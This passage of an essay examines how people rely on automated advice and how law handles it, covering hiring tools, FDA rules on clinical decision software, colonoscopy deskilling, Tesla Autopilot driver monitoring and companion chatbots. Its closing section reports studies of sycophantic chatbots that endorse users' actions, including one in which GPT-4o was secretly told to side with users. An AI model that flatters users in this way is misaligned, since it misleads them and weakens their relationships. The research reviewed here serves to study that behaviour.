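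Low reliance can also cause harm. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed the AI so loosely that any test of strong reliance would probably have exempted it, yet the discriminatory version still biased their choices against women. A small bias in the same direction across thousands of decisions can do a lot of damage, even if it rarely determines any one of them.

How much a threshold leaves out depends on how people use AI, and there is some evidence on this from personal finance. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 6,304 paid volunteers in the United States and India from August to October 2025. About half of the Americans and 44% of the Indians had at least one conversation about financial services. The researchers trained a model to sort these conversations by how much of the decision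 the user gave to the AI. Asking how compound interest works counts as "inform", asking for the best mortgage counts as "shape", and telling the chatbot to transfer £500 counts as "act".

| Share of financial conversations | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one conversation can fall into several groups. In almost all "act" conversations, the AI carried out specific instructions, mostly for budgeting and tracking. The researchers found almost nobody who let the AI choose a financial product and buy it.

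The "shape" figure probably exaggerates AI's influence on financial choices. Its largest category in both countries is solving problems, such as a double charge on a card, which has little to do with choosing a pension. Comparing products came up in about 17% of American conversations. The "act" figure is uncertain because real examples were so rare that the researchers trained their model largely on invented ones. People also had little reason to ask for a transfer if their chatbot could not access their bank account, so the share may rise as AI agents gain that access. The histories show what people asked for, but not whether they took the advice.

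Neither Article 22 nor Local Law 144 covers someone choosing their own mortgage, but lawmakers could write a similar threshold for financial advice. A rule that applied only when the AI executed a decision would have missed more than 99% of these conversations, while one that covered any shaping of a decision would have applied to about half of them, including the disputes over double charges. Bilal and colleagues want regulators to consider how far AI shapes decisions as well as whether it executes them. That seems right, but regulators would face the same measurement problem as they do with the hiring law.

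A legislature could get around that problem by changing who has to prove reliance. It could presume that recruiters rely on any tool an employer buys to rank applicants, and exempt the employer only if a test like the one with hidden rankings showed otherwise. Employers that wanted the exemption would then have a reason to measure what their recruiters do. Spreadsheets that average interview marks would need an explicit exemption. The test would also suit large employers much better than small ones, because a shop that hires two people a year could never collect enough data to show that it doesn't rely on the tool. It would have to accept the duties or do without the software. The law would therefore need to keep those duties cheap for small employers, perhaps by having the software's maker pay for one audit that covers all its customers.

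## Doctors using decision-support software

Whether Article 22 and New York's hiring law apply depends on how much people actually rely on a score. US law on medical software instead considers how much the maker intends doctors to rely on the product. If the maker intends doctors to check the advice, and the software meets three other criteria, it is not a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it as one.

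### Four criteria, none of them accuracy

Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device in the United States, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria that a product must meet:

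1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations, and so not to "rely primarily" on them.

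Under the first criterion, a program that analyses a mammogram for tumours is a device no matter how little the radiologist relies on it, but a program that analyses the radiologist's written report on the same mammogram may not be. Under the third criterion, software that advises patients directly is always a device.

None of the criteria sets a minimum accuracy. Two of the FDA's examples are programs that rank drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports, points out which studies best match the patient, and lists the drugs' warnings. The depression program leaves these out, so it is a device. These classifications would stay the same even if the depression program's rankings were better than the cancer program's, or if no doctor ever opened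 a report.

The FDA addresses accuracy indirectly, by recommending that makers describe how they tested their software and what they found. A doctor could learn from this description that a program performs badly, but the doctor would have to notice the problem because the FDA would not be checking for it.

### What changed in January 2026

The guidance shows makers how the FDA interprets the criteria, but it is not binding. The agency issued a final version in September 2022 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. On January 29 it reissued the new version with a minor correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

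In the 2022 text, reproduced by Innolitics, the FDA based much of its argument on automation bias. It reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept an answer shown alone than one shown in a list of options. It therefore concluded that software giving a single answer, including a risk score, directed the doctor's judgement rather than supporting it, and so failed the third criterion.

The 2026 text omits that argument. A specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unclear why the agency did not change its interpretation instead. They point out that the outcome is the same for developers, but the FDA can withdraw its leniency later.

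| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Device | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score | Device | No enforcement for several kinds, including long-term heart risk |
| Time-critical decision | Device | Device |
| Automation bias | Mainly under criterion 3, linked to single answers and urgency | Under criterion 4, linked to urgency |

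A family doctor might use a program that estimates, as a percentage, a patient's risk of a future heart attack from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, such a program counted as a medical device because it produced a risk score, however well it explained the score. In 2026 the FDA gives a nearly identical product as an example of software it will not regulate. The company should still tell doctors what data the program uses, how it works and whether any of the patient's information is missing.

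If the company changes the program to predict a heart attack in the next 24 hours, it becomes a device that the FDA intends to regulate, because a doctor facing an emergency may not have time to check the advice. The boundary is somewhere beyond 24 hours, but the FDA does not specify where. In another example, the FDA would not regulate a program that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. The law firm Covington notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical" or "clinically appropriate".

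How accurately the program predicts heart attacks does not affect whether the FDA examines it. The FDA would examine only the 24-hour version, even if that version were excellent and the long-term version were poor.

### Too strict or too lenient

Some industry lawyers think the FDA worries too much about automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency supports its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, published before smartphones were common. Sidley (2022) argues that Congress cannot have considered automation bias disqualifying, because all decision-support software involves automation. It also warns that padding a list with unlikely diagnoses could do more harm than good.

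The citation is weak, but there is now much better evidence that doctors follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The drop may be smaller in practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and no patient's health was at stake. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

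Less evidence supports the FDA's old preference for lists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation in which an assistant showed family doctors a changing list of possible diagnoses. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the list and 38.8% if the assistant ran hidden in the background. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the result gives no reason to think that a list solves the problem of doctors following wrong suggestions.

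The opposite criticism is that the 2026 guidance exempts software from regulation even though doctors will depend on it. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and the agency did not ask for public comment first. Gonzalez and Newberger consider some of the FDA's earlier policy overly conservative, but they still question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated.

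Another weakness of the exception for single answers is that it depends on the program's own estimate of probability. One of the FDA's examples is a program that shows several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program overestimates the probability that a patient has indigestion, it will leave out the heart attack that a longer list might have included. The doctor is also more likely to rely on a diagnosis shown without alternatives.

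### Trials of right and wrong advice

Wrong advice from AI can mislead doctors even after they have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases and could consult a language model if they wished. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. According to Sánchez, those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered advice.

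The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports another simulation, which did compare the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. It found that wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below its unaided level, while right advice improved it greatly.

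The best evidence that AI can improve care comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). A higher rate might have indicated that AI was helping radiologists find harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

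Results are mixed for diagnosis in conversation. In a simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and could submit up to three diagnoses for each. They included the right one 74.6% of the time with AI and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult and the doctors could not look anything up, which probably made the AI more useful than it would be in a real clinic. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

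In an earlier trial, Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. They gave 50 physicians written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done much better by relying primarily on the software, but a maker that wants to avoid regulation must not intend them to do so. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so doctors may now lose more accuracy by ignoring good advice.

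Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit most from advice they can check easily. A radiologist can look again at a spot that the software has marked, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the first criterion has an awkward effect, because the FDA always regulates software that marks spots on images, while software that gives written diagnoses, which are harder to check, can avoid regulation.

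### Colonoscopy after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raised by 8.1 percentage points the share of procedures in which doctors find at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without the software once they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and used it only on certain dates. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

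Before doctors started using the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). After they started using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 procedures (22.4%) on days without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the centres also became busier, performing 1,382 of the relevant procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work could have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

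On days when doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill. A heavier workload would also explain the figures, since it would lower detection with or without the software. Nobody can tell from the study which explanation is right, and Budzyń and colleagues later described it as "hypothesis-generating".

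*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Procedures with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
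| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. But the figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a drop to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out some loss of skill. It also could not have detected a decline in finding growths smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish study counted. Like the Polish study, it was not randomised, since every doctor went through the three phases in the same order.

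Even a real decline in skill might not be a reason to stop using AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with reliable software may get less practice at spotting growths but pay more attention to other parts of the procedure. This shift becomes dangerous if the software fails and nobody has kept the old skill. They recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off.

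Detection software analyses images, so it would count as a device in the United States under either version of the guidance. Regulating it as a device would not necessarily reveal deskilling, because a trial that compares doctors with and without AI can show a benefit even while their unaided skill declines.

### Intended use and actual use

A rule about intended use can influence how makers design software. A company that wants to meet the fourth criterion has reason to show its sources, list the data it used and flag what is missing. Some doctors will use this information, particularly for unusual patients.

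The maker has much less control over what happens in the clinic. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and medical history. The FDA would not regulate this product either. A doctor with ten minutes per patient might check the first 20 recommendations, find them all sensible and then stop checking. The doctor now relies primarily on the software, although the maker's intentions have not changed. In its examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, the FDA expects doctors to have "sufficient time and training" to review the evidence, but whether they do depends mostly on their employer.

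The FDA could make the criterion more demanding by testing whether doctors can use the information they get. The guidance already says that some developers may need to run usability tests. Like a pre-sale trial of a hiring tool, these tests could measure how often doctors reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. But a test before release cannot show how doctors will behave after a year of mostly good advice.

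Monitoring after release would therefore have to measure what doctors do. Sánchez proposes tracking how often they override the software and auditing how well they work without it, but acknowledges that both measures still need testing. An override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are catching the software's errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and doctors override 50, they may have caught every error or rejected 50 good recommendations. Someone would have to check which recommendations were right, for example by having specialists review a random sample.

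Measuring skill is harder. Hospitals could do it by using AI on some days and not on others, as the Polish centres did. Comparing the two shows what the software adds, and tracking results on the non-AI days shows whether unaided performance is slipping. Hospitals would also need comparable doctors who do not use AI, to separate lost skill from changes in patients or workload. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes about 820 procedures in each period. At the pace recorded in the Polish study before AI was introduced, one doctor would need almost five years to do that many, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

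Switching off useful software could also harm patients. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 on days with AI, although that gap could be due to chance. Hospitals could instead test doctors on recorded procedures, but doctors may concentrate harder in a test.

The software's accuracy also needs monitoring. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time could not easily have known this. The FDA treats sepsis alerts as devices in both versions of its guidance, but that classification does not ensure that the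 agency has examined a given program. It had not cleared Epic's when MedTech Dive reported on the guidance in 2022.

The Cures Act allows the government to bring exempt software back under regulation if it would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Officials need evidence of harm to use that power, but the device rules don't require makers of exempt software to collect any. Congress could make collecting it a condition of the exemption, with hospitals supplying the data on overrides, outcomes and doctors' performance without the software.

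## Drivers supervising automated steering

Car makers sell driver-assistance systems on the understanding that drivers will check what the system does, just as makers of medical software that avoids FDA review expect doctors to check its recommendations. A doctor may have minutes to do this, but a driver may have five seconds to notice that the car is heading for a parked fire engine. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The recall that followed in December 2023 covered about two million cars and concerned the system's failure to keep drivers attentive rather than the quality of its steering.

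### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes Autopilot as a combination of cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which detects lane markings and keeps the car between them. Tesla classes the combination as Level 2 on a scale from the engineering organisation SAE, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The driver must notice whatever the system misses and take over in time. Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, can also obey traffic signals and change lanes but still needs an attentive driver (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

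Automated steering gets harder to supervise as it improves. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. At 60 miles an hour, the driver watches for almost 17 hours between mistakes and then has a few seconds to react. If an update cuts the rate to one mistake every 10,000 miles, the wait grows to about 167 hours. Over ten million miles, the old version makes 10,000 mistakes, and drivers who miss 1% of them crash 100 times. The new version makes only 1,000, but if drivers miss 10% of them, they still crash 100 times.

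The numbers are invented, but drivers do become less attentive. AgriNews (2023) cites studies showing that people who start using automated technology tend to trust it too much and stop paying attention. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) quotes an owner who sleeps while Full Self-Driving is on: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." The Polish colonoscopy study suggested that doctors might lose skill by relying on AI. If owners lose driving skill in the same way, they would find it even harder to react in those few seconds.

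Unlike in lending, a needless override in driving usually does little harm, such as a moment's delay when a driver brakes for a shadow. A driver who trusts the system and fails to brake for a lorry may die. Regulators therefore have good reason to worry more about overreliance than underreliance here.

### What the crashes had in common

The first death came in May 2016, when a Tesla drove under a tractor-trailer crossing a road in Florida. NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash without seeking a recall, although it criticised how Tesla marketed Autopilot. Other Teslas then hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, and in 2021 the agency opened a new investigation.

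By the end of August 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
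| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

Crashes in the first group killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. The driver would have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. Of the 135 drivers whose responses investigators could establish, 82% either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

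In July 2023 a Tesla in Virginia hit the side of a tractor-trailer crossing its path, much as another Tesla had in Florida seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the tractor-trailer in time to avoid it.

Drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. Its monitoring system checked whether their hands were on the wheel, which is possible while reading a phone.

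Other crashes happened after drivers overrode Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel could cancel Autosteer but leave cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. A reminder to hold the wheel would not help a driver who thinks the car is still steering.

The braking figures come only from crashes. They leave out drivers who looked up in time, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Autopilot users miss hazards. NHTSA also did not establish that the drivers who crashed would have crashed less without Autopilot, since distracted drivers also crash when they steer for themselves. It could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve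 airbags.

### Why weak controls counted as a defect

NHTSA said that drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable and that the car's design encouraged it, though Tesla could argue that the drivers had ignored clear instructions. After comparing Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems, NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers' attention with a system they could use with few restrictions.

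Autopilot resisted when drivers adjusted the steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed lane-keeping by themselves. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Competitors used words such as "assist" and "team".

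By this reasoning, the more confidence a car's automated steering inspires, the more closely the car needs to monitor its driver. A crude system that drifts toward the kerb every mile keeps its driver alert and may need only a weak monitor. A smoother system with the same monitor could be defective even though it makes fewer mistakes.

In August 2025 a Miami jury also found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay more than $240 million. Tesla said it would appeal, according to PBS. That December, a California judge ruled that the company had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Senator Markey's office cited this ruling in a June 2026 letter about Tesla's safety statistics. The statistics included a claim of "85% less crashes" with Full Self-Driving, which gives drivers who believe it less reason to keep watching the road.

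### The recall and the follow-up

Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes Tesla made in a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on two models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It monitored drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and when they approached traffic controls off the highway. It also suspended drivers from using Autopilot for one week if their inattention forced it to switch off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.

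The fifth part dealt with accidental overrides. Drivers could choose a setting in which steering by hand cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises the system is off.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate shows how many cars have the new software, but not whether their drivers pay more attention, so it is weaker evidence that the problem is nearly solved than it would be in a recall of a faulty brake part.

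On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened a second one into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars, with no recorded injuries. When testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent accidental overrides was off by default on recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible".

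The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had put roughly 17 crashes a month into the same three groups, so 20 in about four months could be an improvement. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars known to have the update. The camera test is stronger evidence, though it does not apply to cars whose cameras can see the driver.

In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had tested the changes on people and how many crashes it expected them to prevent. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, 2024). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry.

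Tesla could have produced much better evidence by sending the update to a random half of its cars first. At 17 crashes a month across all the cars, the half without the update would have had about 51 in six months. If the update halved the risk, the updated cars would have had about 25, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But a million drivers would have waited six months for a safety fix. A shorter trial would have been easier to defend, but could have detected only a very large effect.

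NHTSA's newer investigations of Full Self-Driving examine the system as well as the driver. One, which covers about 2.9 million cars, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. It will assess what the system detects and what warnings it gives, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Another concerns poor visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system either failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly or warned the driver only immediately before impact, a fault that better driver monitoring would not fix.

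### How drivers adapt to reminders

A September 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, examined what drivers do after weeks of reminders to pay attention. Fourteen people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Together they drove more than 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 attention warnings.

As drivers got used to the car's attention reminders, they spent more of the time around each warning looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel. Far fewer warnings escalated to a more urgent stage after the first week, which a company could present as evidence that reminders work, but drivers had learned that a nudge of the wheel would satisfy the car. The study had only fourteen drivers, too few to show how common this is, and it did not compare different kinds of reminder. Its results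 are a better argument against using a nudge to test attention than against reminding drivers at all.

IIHS also rates the safeguards. Its highest rating requires a system to monitor both where drivers look and what their hands are doing, to warn them in several ways, and to slow the car and lock them out if they do not respond. In March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Both Tesla systems were rated poor, although IIHS had tested software from before the recall. The ratings assess the safeguards' design rather than their effect on crashes, and IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

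Monitoring drivers' eyes does not solve the problem either. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads and uses a camera to check that they are watching. In two crashes in 2024, Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at highway speed and killed three people. Shepardson reports for Reuters that neither driver tried to brake. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, concluded that overreliance contributed to both crashes (NTSB, March 2026). Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. A camera may also be unable to detect whether a driver facing the road is taking in what they see.

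Other drivers defeat the monitor on purpose. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, asked what NHTSA knew about this, citing 43 videos that NBC News had found of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The videos cannot show how common this is, but they are evidence that the safeguards sometimes fail completely.

Popa reports that Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message encouraging drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. The car is then using its attention monitor to recommend more reliance on the software. The safest advice would be to stop and rest, though Tesla might reply, perhaps correctly, that a tired driver is safer with the software on than off.

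Suspending a driver's access to automated steering is harder to get around with a nudge of the wheel. Some Tesla owners use Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), so losing a system like it for a week would be a real penalty. But suspension also leaves an inattentive person to drive without help.

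### Rules that apply before a crash

NHTSA used its power over defects because the United States has no specific standard for how well a car must monitor its driver. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB criticised the "overall lack of federal guidelines" for Level 2 systems. Europe sets requirements that cars must meet before sale.

| | US defect law | UN Regulation 171 | EU General Safety Regulation |
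|---|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | Any car with a safety defect | Cars with driver-supervised steering and speed control | All new cars |
| When it applies | After evidence of a defect | Before sale | Before sale |
| Driver monitoring | No set standard | Escalating warnings, then loss of the system | Warnings for drowsiness and distraction |

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires a car to check whether the driver is disengaged, give increasingly urgent warnings, and respond safely if the driver does nothing. It also restricts misleading descriptions of what a system can do, which addresses NHTSA's complaint about the name "Autopilot".

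The Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving under this regulation in April 2026. Its assessment took eighteen months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of European driving, according to Popa. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how well the monitoring performed. Five other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system. The quiz can show that drivers know they must watch the road, but the crashes NHTSA studied suggest that this knowledge is not enough to keep them watching it.

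The EU's separate rules apply even to cars that cannot steer themselves. Since July 2026, every new car must warn drivers who look down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour or faster. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes with timing data, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A driver who looked down just as such a hazard appeared would have had less than 1.5 seconds left after the warning. The rule could still prevent crashes by discouraging long glances, but drivers can also crash after looking down for less than the limit.

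### Cameras pointed at the driver

A camera that can recognise inattention also records the driver's face, and sometimes passengers, for hours at a time. Owners may reasonably worry that an insurer, an employer or the police will want the footage. The EU's regulation limits this risk by requiring monitoring systems to keep only the data they need, delete it immediately after processing and not give it to third parties.

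Protecting drivers' privacy makes it harder to learn whether monitoring works. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for every warning strike and suspension on each recalled car, with dates and the vehicle's identification number. These records could show whether the same drivers keep getting suspended, but they are also a history of individual behaviour. NHTSA separately asked for weekly totals of warnings by car model, which reveal much less about any one person. A regulator could combine such totals with crash counts and ask for individual records only after a crash. It would still need tests with volunteers to find out whether drivers who trigger fewer warnings are watching the road.

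### Cars that need no supervisor

The most radical objection is that regulators should stop trying to improve supervision and encourage cars that do not need it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). These are the company's own figures and apply only to the places where it operates, but they are far better evidence of safety than anything available for Autopilot.

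When a car has no driver, the software is again an appropriate target for regulators, although software can also be hard to fix. Waymo issued a recall because its cars might pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and it had updated every affected car by November 17, 2025. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's investigation happened after that date, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

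Waymo's results do not make it safe for a Tesla owner to stop watching the road, and millions of cars that need supervision will remain in use for years. If their software improves gradually, drivers will have more and more reason to look away before it is good enough to drive unsupervised. Regulators could require manufacturers either to accept legal responsibility for the driving on specified roads, as the operator of a driverless taxi must, or to show in trials that ordinary owners still notice hazards in time after months of using the system.

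## People who turn to chatbots for advice and company

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort, address how conversations affect the user. New York's law took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026 and China's in July 2026. China's rules go furthest because they treat dependence on a chatbot as a harm in itself.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

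A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people and reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. This figure appears to average percentage-point gaps across three sets of questions. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time, a gap of 48 points. But these rates count only replies that took a clear side, and a typical model took one in just 885 cases.

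The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Since the models had to choose between two verdicts, choosing at random would have given about the same result. Telling flattery from poor judgement would also require the models' verdicts on posters the forum had supported.

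Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat their actions as justified. The other half got a version instructed to treat their actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the study's 2025 preprint. Compared with the second group, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

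The effect was larger when 1,605 other people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in another. In messages to the other person, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. All of these results are based on intentions or practice messages, and nobody checked whether participants with a real conflict later apologised.

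The comparison also has a flaw, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. It included no neutral chatbot, so the gap could arise because flattery discourages apologies or because disapproval encourages them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In their test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the disapproving chatbot may have caused part of the difference.

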